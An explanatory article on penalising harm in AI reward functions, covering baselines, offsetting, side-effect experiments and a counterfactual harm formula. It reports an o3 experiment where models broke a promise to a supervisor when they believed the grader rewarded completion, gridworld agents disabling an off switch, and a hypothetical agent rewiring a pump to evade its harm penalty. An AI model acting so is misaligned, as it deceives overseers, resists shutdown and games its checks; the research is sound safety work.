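# Penalising harm in an AI's reward function, and the problem of defining harm

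## Reward, penalty and moral constraint

A harm penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI system's reward in proportion to the harm they attribute to the system. It is one of several ways to put a moral limit on how a system does its task. To specify the penalty, designers have to express harm as a number, but philosophers still disagree about what harm is.

### Reward functions and policies

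The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for problems that call for a sequence of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that acts in an environment and observes what comes back. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The reward function, R(s, a), assigns a number to taking action a in situation s, and the aim is a policy π that makes the expected total as large as possible:

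V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

The E stands for an average over everything that chance might do between the first step and the last.

Reward functions can be very short. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas set on small grids and tracks, uses one with four lines: +100 when the landmark is first reached, −100 when an agent newly comes to harm, 0 once the episode is over, and −0.1 for any other step, to penalise delay. Designers can also replace the formula with people's direct ratings of the behaviour, or with a neural network trained to predict those ratings. In each case, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains, training amounts to a search through possible policies for one that scores well.

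Whether a trained system pursues the reward formula itself depends partly on how it uses the formula. A planner that scores every option with the formula and picks the highest has the formula as its objective. In much of modern reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses the reward to adjust the policy, and the policy then acts without using the formula.

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training a system with reward need not make it seek reward. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pushing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The push strengthens whatever computations led to the rubbish going in, such as steering towards things that look like rubbish, but the robot need not want the button pushed. Turner grants that training selects for high reward, but replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes with high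 reward. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures whose main aim is genetic fitness. The essay limits its claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, without a model of the environment. Turner had not yet worked out how the argument changes for language models, which learn from a great deal of text before any reinforcement learning starts.

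In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on that gap. They took saved states of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and finetuned the copies on invented documents. The first copy learned that the grader (the automated process that scores answers) rewards finishing the task, and the second that it rewards honesty. Both then faced a coding job that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. With states saved late in the run, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With early states, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's good conduct therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This doesn't refute Turner outright, because a model may follow the grader for the sake of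 some further end, and the experiment doesn't separate that from wanting approval as such.

A policy trained under a harm penalty might learn to avoid hurting people only where it predicts that its behaviour will be scored, though Højmark and colleagues did not test such a penalty. A harm penalty can therefore fail in two ways. The designers may write down the wrong formula (goal misspecification), or they may write down a good one and the system may learn something else that scored equally well in training (goal misgeneralisation). In a known case of misgeneralisation, designers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right. Defining harm well addresses only misspecification.

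### The penalty template

Nearly every proposal for a harm penalty has the same shape:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × harm

The harm weight, λ (lambda), is the number of units of task reward that one unit of harm cancels. Harm is measured against a baseline, the course of events used for comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) makes the general point that good and bad have meaning only relative to a reference. The baseline is usually what would have happened had the agent done nothing, and the action that represents doing nothing is called the null action. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) allow any default action instead, such as a placebo when assessing a new medicine, or the standard treatment when assessing a negligent doctor.

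The four-line reward in MoralityGym has no such comparison. It gives −100 when harm occurs, even if the same harm would have happened anyway.

An early version of the template penalised impact in general rather than harm. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) imagines an AI with a task such as curing cancer or filtering spam, and gives it the utility function U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R measures how far the AI changes the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The paper recommends giving u a ceiling that the AI can easily approach, and leaving R without one. Otherwise a large enough gain on the task would outweigh any amount of disruption.

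Richens and colleagues use a formula of the same form, V = U − λh, but their U is the utility of the person affected, so it already drops when that person is hurt. An agent with λ = 0 still counts the injury, but it treats a unit of harm and a unit of benefit as cancelling out. Setting λ above zero gives a unit of harm 1 + λ times the weight of a unit of benefit. Where the task reward is a company's earnings, with no term for anyone's health, only the λ term accounts for injuries, so they count for nothing when λ = 0.

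That second situation is the main practical reason for wanting a penalty. People specify tasks by what they want done and leave out the many things they would be appalled to see done along the way. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, add that moral conduct is harder to specify than a task because it has no agreed set of right answers, and judgements of it depend on who makes them, when, and in what context.

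The other reason is that ordinary morality already has this structure. People may pursue their own projects, within limits on what they may do to others. Richens and colleagues cite the medical maxim "first, do no harm", which puts a doctor's duty not to injure patients before the duty to benefit them, and John Stuart Mill's harm principle, a foundation of classical liberalism. A designer could turn the maxim into a flat ban. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of ethical principles for machines, describes a version that forbids any action that causes harm, and notes that it gives no guidance when every available action harms someone. A penalty still ranks the options in such a case, but it also allows enough task reward to outweigh a given amount of harm. A hard constraint, which no amount of reward can override, would rule this out.

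### From Asimov's First Law to a planning program

The best-known rule against harm by machines comes from fiction. It is the first of the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov published in his 1942 short story "Runaround". It says that a robot "may not injure a human being" or, "through inaction, allow a human being ...". The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders unless this conflicts with the First, and the Third requires them to protect themselves unless this conflicts with either of the others. Asimov traced the inaction clause to a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, in which the speaker forbids killing but sees no need to strive "officiously" to keep people alive.

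Asimov also tried taking the clause out. In "Little Lost Robot", people work under low doses of radiation that are safe for humans but ruinous to robots, and the robots keep destroying themselves in needless rescues. The makers therefore build some robots with only the first half of the law. A character then realises that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Philosophers have long disputed the moral difference between injuring someone and allowing harm, and anyone designing a harm penalty has to take a side.

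In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni (1994), computer scientists at the University of Washington, ask what it would take to implement the law on a computer. They begin with two examples of machines that cause harm while doing exactly what they were told. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

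Weld and Etzioni's remedy uses two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must not break at any step of its plan, such as every file having a copy on tape. A "restore" constraint names a condition that the agent may break along the way but should put right by the end, for instance by recompressing files that it had to unpack. The agent should refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaking a "dont-disturb" constraint, such as an order to free disk space when the only way to do so is to destroy valuable files. It should still carry out an order if doing so leaves a "restore" constraint unmet.

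The method works by checking each action before it enters the plan. Suppose the planner considers deleting a paper that exists only on disk. It compares the effect of the deletion with every dont-disturb constraint and finds a conflict. It can then drop the deletion and look for another way to free space, or it can copy the paper to tape first, after which deleting it breaks nothing. (If the deletion did damage only under certain conditions, the planner could also make sure that those conditions didn't hold.)

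Both constraints use the state of the world when the command is given as their reference point, which is in effect a baseline. If a file that ought to be private is already readable at the start, the agent has no duty to protect it; it must only avoid exposing more. The baseline could be this simple because Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete information and is the only cause of change. Under those assumptions, the starting state is the same as the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. The two can differ when something else also changes the world, and Weld and Etzioni listed the static world among the assumptions that most needed weakening.

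Weld and Etzioni made less progress with Asimov's second clause, the duty to intervene. They call an agent vigilant if it prevents people from harming themselves, and they sketch how to extend the constraints to other people's actions, but they foresee several problems. The agent doesn't know what other users are trying to achieve, so it might tidy away their work in progress. Users would probably find it extremely annoying. With incomplete information, it might turn down useful jobs and spend all its time looking for dangers to avert. *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics* (Tait, 2025), a preprint that attempts its own formal version of the laws, credits the 1994 paper with capturing the duty to intervene, but Weld and Etzioni left that duty as an open problem.

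They also considered using a utility function over states of the world, which is the approach that harm penalties take, but set it aside. It would let an agent trade harm against other things, but the agent would have to look for the best plan rather than an acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. Their constraints took less computation to check but could express less. "To make an omelet, you have to break some eggs", they write. A weighted penalty sets how much harm to accept for a given benefit, though the weight may be wrong, while a list of forbidden effects doesn't set an amount at all.

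Neither approach defines "harm". Tait points out that if annoyance counts as psychological harm, a robot under the First Law might never do anything, since almost any action may annoy somebody. Tait proposes a legal threshold of expected damage to each person, below which the law does not apply. Tennant and colleagues consider it still very difficult to define harm generally for a robot working in open-ended surroundings, because harm means such different things in different places.

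### A factory in a town of 1,000 people

In an invented example, a town has 1,000 inhabitants, of whom 900 are healthy. Ten of those 900 will fall ill this year whatever the agent does. The agent manages an investment and can build a cheap plant, which earns 50 and whose fumes make 20 other people ill; a clean plant, which earns 30 and makes no one else ill; or nothing, which earns 0.

If building nothing is the null action and each extra illness counts as one unit of harm, the harm is 20 for the cheap plant and 0 for the clean one. The cheap plant then scores 50 − 20λ and the clean plant scores 30.

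| | Build nothing | Clean plant | Cheap plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Illnesses caused | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Healthy people at the end | 890 | 890 | 870 |
| Score at λ = 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Score at λ = 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Score at λ = 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Score at λ = 2 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Score at λ = 3 | 0 | 30 | −10 |

The agent builds the cheap plant only if 50 − 20λ is greater than 30, that is, if λ is below 1. The cheap plant earns 20 more than the clean one and makes 20 more people ill, so choosing it means accepting one more illness for each extra unit of earnings. At λ = 1 the two plants tie, and above that the agent builds the clean one.

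The threshold depends on the agent's other options. Without the clean plant, the agent would compare the cheap plant with building nothing, and would build the cheap plant and make 20 people ill at any λ below 2.5. The threshold also depends on the units. If the accountants recorded the same earnings as 50,000 and 30,000, the threshold between the two plants would be 1,000. A value of λ therefore has no moral meaning unless the units of reward and harm are known.

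A planner that computes this table with λ = 2 will build the clean plant. A system trained on many such cases with λ = 2 will have received more reward for clean plants than for cheap ones, and its behaviour in a town unlike those in its training will depend on what it learned from those cases.

The example came out neatly because its description settled several things that the template leaves open. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a paper on penalties for unwanted changes to an agent's surroundings, observes that designers can choose the baseline and the measure of deviation from it separately, and there are further choices beyond those:

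- Which baseline? Against the town as it stood at the start, with 900 healthy people, even the clean plant comes with ten illnesses that it did nothing to bring about.
- Which measure of harm? The table counts a week of coughing and a fatal lung disease as one illness each.
- Does harm that the agent could have prevented count, or only harm that it caused? If the agent could pay for a vaccine that would save the ten, the penalty as written gives it no reason to do so.
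- How large should λ be, and should any amount of earnings be able to outweigh an illness?
- Which proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for harm, should the agent use when it can't tell whose illness came from the fumes? A count of healthy people is easy to obtain, and an agent can raise it in more ways than by sparing the 20.

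## What counts as doing nothing

The factory example relied on the assumption that building nothing was the right baseline. Researchers have proposed several other baselines, mostly in work on side effects, the unwanted changes that an agent makes to its surroundings while doing its task. A penalty on side effects covers more kinds of change than a harm penalty does, but both need a baseline.

### The starting state

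The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. The penalty at step t depends on how far the current state sₜ is from the starting state s₀, so nobody has to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This baseline suited Weld and Etzioni's static world, in which only the agent changed anything.

Where other things change too, the agent is penalised for changes it didn't make, so it has a reason to prevent them, which is called interference. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* illustrates this with a small simulated sushi restaurant, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so it counts as a departure from the starting state, and the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. A penalty on harm alone wouldn't apply to the meal, but it would still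 penalise the agent for a climber's broken leg, which would give the agent a reason to keep people off mountains.

In the factory town, the same comparison would give the agent a reason to prevent the ten unrelated illnesses, which most people would welcome. The baseline can't distinguish welcome interference from unwelcome. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of these proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) drop the starting-state baseline early on because they don't think keeping the world in its starting state is desirable.

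*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines interference exactly. An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the default course of events. So if the task reward is removed and some policy scores higher on the side-effect term than following the default does, that term creates an incentive to interfere.

### A world without the AI

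In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline the world in which the AI was never switched on. They imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal gets through and ¬X that it doesn't. The AI estimates what the world will be like given X and given ¬X, and the penalty grows with the difference. The designers can make the chance of a blocked signal as small as they like, because a probability conditional on ¬X doesn't depend on how likely ¬X is.

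The designers would also seal the AI off so that people couldn't see whether it was running. Any visible difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions rather than its mere existence. One difficulty is that after a failed start, people would wonder what had gone wrong and try again, so the baseline would soon contain a running AI. Armstrong and Levinstein mention possible remedies in a footnote but don't work them out.

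Their baseline is a set of possible worlds, each with a probability, and later writers disagree about whether that is an advantage. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, think it may be. In a chaotic environment, even a harmless movement makes the world diverge from any single imagined course of events, so a penalty based on that course would punish almost everything the agent did. Averaging over outside disturbances might avoid this, though they knew of no one who had built such a penalty.

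Krakovna and colleagues give a case that supports the opposite conclusion. A person walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in those 10% of cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. If the agent compares outcomes with the average, in which the vase usually survives, the person's accident looks like a departure it should prevent. The agent instead needs to compare outcomes with what this person was going to do on this occasion, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to do that outside a simulator. A harm penalty needs the same kind of comparison, since it depends on whether this particular person would have been better off otherwise.

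### Inaction from the start, and the vase on the belt

A simpler baseline keeps the agent in the world but has it do nothing. The designers simulate t null actions in a row from the starting state, each with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, and compare the result with the actual state at step t. This baseline differs slightly from the never-switched-on baseline because people may react to an agent that just stands there.

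This baseline solves the restaurant problem. The customer eats the sushi in the simulated world too, so the meal no longer counts against the agent. But the baseline creates a different problem, known as offsetting.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* illustrates offsetting with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, which earns a reward of 50. In the baseline, the agent does nothing and the vase breaks, so once the agent has saved the vase, the world differs from the baseline at every later step and the penalty keeps growing. Suppose, with invented figures, that each step of difference adds 1 to the penalty and that 19 steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase safe, it ends with 50 − 19 = 31. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after 4 steps of difference, it ends with 50 − 4 = 46. The agent therefore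 collects the reward for saving the vase and then lets it break.

Unlike the invented penalty, which applies to any difference from the baseline, good or bad, a harm penalty applies only to losses. A rescue would therefore incur no penalty, and the agent would have no reason to undo it. But the penalty wouldn't deter the agent from undoing it either. If an agent saves a patient who would otherwise have died, and later kills that patient for some small gain, the patient is no worse off than in the baseline, so the penalty is zero.

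Offsetting also becomes more dangerous as time passes. Naiff and Goel point out that people make decisions based on a change, so reversing it long afterwards may do severe harm.

### Inaction from the present step

The stepwise baseline branches off from the previous state instead of the starting state. At each step, it is the world that would have resulted if the agent had acted exactly as it did up to then and taken the null action only at the current step. The agent is penalised for each effect once, when it causes it. After the agent takes the vase off the belt, the next comparison begins from a world in which the vase is safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Killing the rescued patient would count as a new harm.

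In its plain form, this baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is intact, as it would be if the agent had held on. A moment later, the vase is already falling and will smash even if the agent does nothing. The state after each step is no worse than it would be if the agent had taken the null action at that step, so the agent is never penalised for breaking the vase.

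The usual fix is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing more. The designers run two, one starting from the state after the agent's action and the other from the state after the null action. The vase breaks in the first run and stays intact in the second, so the agent receives the penalty at the step when it lets go. Comparing the two runs at one later moment is simple but misses whatever happens afterwards, so *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* adds up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones.

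Rollouts are also flawed, because they simulate the agent taking one action and then freezing. Lindner and colleagues observe that when an agent considers a jump, the rollout leaves out the landing, so the penalty treats a safe jump as a fall. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

Krakovna and colleagues found a further gap, which they illustrate with an agent that has to go to a shop. To leave the house it must open the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent receives the same penalty whether or not it then closes the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to close the door. A baseline of inaction from the start would give it one, because in that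 baseline the agent never opened the door and the vase is intact.

Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, because the agent is undoing its own earlier action, but here the designers want it to. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, so it should undo the side effects. It took the vase off the belt to keep it whole, so it should leave the vase intact. The stepwise baseline rules out both kinds of offsetting, while the baseline of inaction from the start allows both.

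They recommend inaction from the start, with a change to the task reward. Designers would reward every state in which the vase is whole, not just the act of saving it, so the agent would lose its reward if it broke the vase. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage that comes with the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, only rewards that arrive bit by bit. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

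They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which things affect which. The agent would have to leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal, but could undo anything else. This works only for tasks with a definite goal, and only if someone has the graph. Naiff and Goel consider a cruder compromise, in which the agent compares a plan covering the next few steps with inaction over the same period. The agent could then close a door it had opened, and would have no reason to reverse what it did years ago, but effects that appear after the period ends would still go unpenalised.

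### What the gridworld experiments found

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tested these baselines in gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds, and the published scores are averages over 20 repetitions. A score of 1 meant the behaviour the designers wanted, and 0 the behaviour they feared.

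On another board, besides the sushi and vase ones, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route only by pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the side and can push it back later. The table gives the results for one measure of change, which is how much the agent's actions reduce its ability to reach other states of the world. States that take longer to reach count for less.

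| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away | Leaves the vase safe | Takes the longer route |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the dish alone | Puts the vase back | Takes the longer route |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Leaves the dish alone | Leaves the vase safe | Takes the longer route |

Only the stepwise baseline passed all three tests with this measure. Inaction from the start also passed when the designers penalised only irreversible losses. The agent can reverse taking a vase off a belt, so it had no penalty to avoid. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, failed on the box board with every baseline. Any push of the box is irreversible, so that measure gave both routes the maximum penalty.

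With the starting state as baseline, the crude measure passed the sushi test only because the agent couldn't return to that state whatever it did. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum and didn't affect what the agent did with the dish. Krakovna (2018) reports in *AI Safety*, a blog post on an earlier round of these experiments, that an agent penalised for losing the ability to return to the starting state did take the dish.

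These boards are better for exposing bad penalties than for confirming good ones. Krakovna explains that the belt was designed so that an agent with no penalty would behave correctly, and in the later experiments such an agent scored 0.8 on the sushi board and 0.98 on the vase board. The experimenters also tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever scored best on a measure of what the designers actually wanted, which was hidden from the agent. Designers have no such measure outside a test. The failures are more informative because they persisted at every weight tried. Even a tiny penalty can cause offsetting, since once the agent has collected its reward of 50, it can only improve its score by reducing the penalty.

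On another board, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. When the baseline was inaction from the start, the agent disabled the switch under two measures that penalised only losses of options, but not under the versions that penalised any difference from the baseline. This result is directly relevant to harm penalties, which also count only losses.

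Krakovna and colleagues later isolated the effect of having a baseline. They gave agents a bonus for keeping possible future tasks within reach, with and without a comparison to inaction from the start. The agent never took the sushi when the comparison was included, but took it in every round without it, because a dish can't be used in future tasks once it has been eaten. When they replaced the exact calculation with a neural network's estimate, which larger problems would require, adding the comparison reduced interference from 0.64 incidents per round to 0.05.

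Adding the baseline had no effect on the other damage. With or without it, the network version averaged 0.12 side effects per round on a board with a breakable vase in the agent's path, and 1.04 on the hardest board, a puzzle with three boxes. An agent with no bonus averaged 1 and 3 on the same boards. Krakovna and colleagues also proved that their version gives no incentive to interfere in a world without chance events, but they had no such proof for worlds with them.

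### When stopping is dangerous

On all of these boards, the agent can stand still as a null action that does no damage, but a car at speed has no such action. Lindner and colleagues note that if an agent driving on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. The stepwise baseline is then always a crash, and the agent is penalised only for results worse than that. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of spilling coffee in the car, for which the agent would not be penalised because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

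Measuring inaction from the start of the task doesn't always help. If the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, doing nothing from that point would also cause a crash. A baseline in which the agent was never switched on works better here, because the human would have kept driving. That baseline wouldn't help if the car had never had another driver.

Similarly, if a surgical robot stops halfway through an operation, the patient bleeds to death. The stepwise baseline compares the robot's actions with stopping, so the robot could carelessly cut a nerve and get no penalty. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the comparison is with never having begun the operation. That is fairer for judging the decision to operate, but poor for judging how well the robot operates, because if the patient would have died without surgery, the robot again gets no penalty for cutting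 the nerve.

A third case is a service that people have come to depend on. Suppose an ambulance service has replaced its human dispatchers with an AI system. If the system abruptly stops answering calls, it is taking the null action, and the stepwise penalty is zero however many callers die. A baseline of inaction from the start gives a better answer, because the service would still have its dispatchers. But those dispatchers have now left their jobs, and a system that tried to move back towards that baseline by handing calls to them would do the kind of damage that Naiff and Goel warn about.

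The researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues hold that it should represent a safe policy that harms neither the agent nor its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues hold that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because it is meant to filter out results that the agent didn't cause. Standing still meets both descriptions for a cleaning robot, but in the car example, the default baseline filters out damage that the agent could have avoided and was supposed to avoid.

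### Choosing a default action

Designers can instead compare the agent's behaviour with an acceptable course of action, such as following the road or giving standard care. Lindner and colleagues suggest having experts design a policy they know to be safe, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control tasks as an open problem.

Richens and colleagues allow any action to serve as the default, but they regard a question about harm as incomplete until the person asking it chooses one. They deny that one default suits every situation. The default can also be a policy that selects actions at random, such as one that picks among the treatments doctors commonly give.

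Medical examples from Richens and colleagues show how much the calculated harm depends on the choice of default. Suppose a patient who needs treatment goes without it and dies. If a passing bystander failed to act, the researchers take "no treatment" as the default, and the harm is zero because the bystander did what the default prescribes. If a doctor whose guidelines required a particular treatment failed to act, they take that treatment as the default, and the expected harm is greater than zero. The inaction, the death and the medical facts can be identical in the two cases. The difference is the doctor's duty to treat, which enters the calculation only through the choice of default.

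Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and needn't be the morally preferable action. Medical researchers compare drugs with placebos without believing that patients ought to receive placebos. This is a good answer for describing a drug, because a researcher can report several comparisons side by side. But a reward function has to return a single number, so its designer must choose one default, or a rule for combining several, and that choice determines what the agent is penalised for.

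The most respectable default isn't always the cautious choice. In another of their examples, a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the treatment. The harm is zero if the default is following the guidelines, because the doctor's action is then compared with itself, but it is greater than zero if the default is no treatment. An agent with standard care as its default can therefore repeat every fault of standard care without penalty. With no treatment as its default, it would be penalised for the allergic reactions but not for failing to treat patients it was supposed to treat.

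In the bystander and doctor cases, people dispute whether failing to help was a harm at all, and the designer settles that question by choosing the default, before any harm is calculated. The designer still has to decide what counts as a loss and how heavily to weigh it, and whether a patient would have survived remains a question of fact.

### Whether an agent can move its own baseline

An agent penalised for doing worse than a baseline can reduce the penalty by doing better or by making the baseline worse. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, explains that the agent cannot make the baseline worse if the baseline is the starting state or inaction from the start, since neither depends on what the agent has done. The stepwise baseline does depend on the agent's actions, because it begins from the previous state, which the agent helped bring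 about.

Suppose an agent looks after a building, and a job with a reward of 10 would flood the cellar and do 12 units of damage. With a harm weight of 1, the job scores 10 − 12 = −2, so the agent turns it down. Now suppose the agent can first give up 1 unit of reward to rewire the pump so that the cellar floods unless the agent resets the pump at every step. Under the plain stepwise baseline, the rewiring incurs no harm penalty because it has no immediate effect. When the job comes up, doing nothing would flood the cellar anyway, so the penalty for flooding it is zero. The agent takes the job, floods the cellar and scores 10 − 1 = 9.

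*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit its own choices later. The agent in the cellar is time-inconsistent in this sense because it gives up 1 unit of reward to remove its option of standing by harmlessly.

An inaction rollout would catch the trick if it ran long enough to include the flood. The agent would incur a penalty of 12 when it did the rewiring, and the whole scheme would score 10 − 1 − 12 = −3. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the cellar stays dry in the baseline, and the agent incurs the penalty when the flood happens.

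Even that protection lasts for only one task. An agent that does many jobs in succession can end one job in a way that makes inaction look worse at the start of the next. A default such as standard care can also change, though more slowly. If an AI system treated most of a hospital's patients, its usual practices would eventually become the standard of care, and the penalty would no longer count any harm they caused.

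## Harm as a loss compared with the default action

Once designers have chosen a default action, they can ask how much worse off a person is than she would have been under that action. Philosophers had already defined harm by this kind of comparison, and Richens and colleagues turned the definition into a formula that a program can compute.

### The counterfactual comparative account

According to the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. Carlson (2018) gives this as a standard formulation. The formulation also covers events that nobody causes, such as storms, and defines benefit the same way, with "worse off" in place of "better off". Rabenberg, in *Harm*, credits the philosopher Joel Feinberg with an influential version from 1986. Adam Wingårdh calls such accounts dominant, though he argues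 against them in a new paper, the subject of LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026).

On this account, an action can harm someone who still ends up well off. If a thief takes half of a lottery winner's prize, the winner is still rich, but the theft harms her because she would have been richer without it. Ending up in a bad state is also not enough to count as being harmed, so neither plant in the factory town harms the ten people who would have fallen ill anyway.

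A penalty also requires a measure of how much harm was done, and the account provides one. As Pitcovski (2022) describes it in *Explaining Harm*, an event is harmful to the extent that the person would have been better off without it. Pitcovski ultimately rejects the account but grants that it deals well with harms of deprivation. For example, a painless death counts as a harm because of the life that the person loses.

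This account of harm requires working out what would have happened otherwise. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it in terms of the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur, meaning an imagined world that otherwise differs as little as possible from ours. A program can't look up the closest possible world, so Richens and colleagues use a causal model instead. They also compare the act with a chosen default action rather than with the act's absence.

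### The formula and the causal model

Suppose an agent takes action a in context x, and outcome y follows. The context is everything relevant that the action can't affect, such as a patient's medical history. U is the utility of the person affected. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(default, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced in this same case, and the sum runs over all such outcomes. P is the probability of each one, given what actually happened. The max term is zero if the person did at least as well as she would have under the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

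Before acting, the agent doesn't know y, so it averages h over the possible outcomes. It takes the maximum in each case before averaging. For example, if a drug raises utility by 10 for half of all patients and lowers it by 10 for the other half, the average change is zero, but the expected harm is 5.

To find the probability of y*, Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model. Each equation in the model computes one quantity from its causes and a chance factor that stands for everything unobserved. Given values for the chance factors, the equations determine everything else. To answer a counterfactual question, the researchers first use what happened to work out which values the chance factors could have had. They then switch the action to the default and run the equations again with those same values.

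This kind of model assumes that the chance factors would have come out the same under the other action. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* that the counterfactual comparative account of harm faces a problem if physical processes involve chance. The model avoids that question by assuming an answer.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

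The causal model has three independent chance factors. Half of all patients are robust, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. An untreated patient recovers if she is robust. A patient on treatment 1 recovers if she is robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 recovers if she is not allergic.

With Treatment 1, therefore, only patients who are both resistant and not robust die, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the total. Treatment 2 has the same death rate. With a utility of 1 for recovery and 0 for death, the results for 1,000 patients are as follows.

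| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Die | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Expected harm per patient | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected benefit per patient | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The same calculation works for a single patient. If a patient dies after treatment 2, she must have been allergic. Being allergic is independent of being robust, so there is a 50% chance that she would have recovered untreated, and the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients on treatment 2 die, the expected harm before treatment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If a patient dies after treatment 1, she can't have been robust, so she would have died anyway and the harm is zero.

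Treatment 2 kills 200 people, but the formula counts only 100 of them as harmed, because the disease would have killed the other 100. Philosophers disagree about whether killing someone who was about to die anyway harms them.

The figure of 0.1 also depends on allergy and robustness being independent. If every allergic patient were robust, the expected harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be zero. The recovery rate would be 80% in each case, so the harm can't be calculated from a trial that records only how many patients recover under each treatment.

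For both treatments, benefit minus harm equals the gain over no treatment, which is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Treatment 1 gives 0.3 − 0, and treatment 2 gives 0.4 − 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality always holds (their theorem 1). In any one case the person either gains or loses by the action, so either her harm or her benefit is zero, and her change in utility is her benefit minus her harm. The equality therefore also holds when averaged over cases.

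An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has no reason to prefer treatment 1. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors do prefer it because it never kills a patient who would have lived without treatment.

### Subtracting the harm

The penalised objective V = U − λh breaks the tie. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 for any harm weight λ, while treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent chooses treatment 1 whenever λ is above zero.

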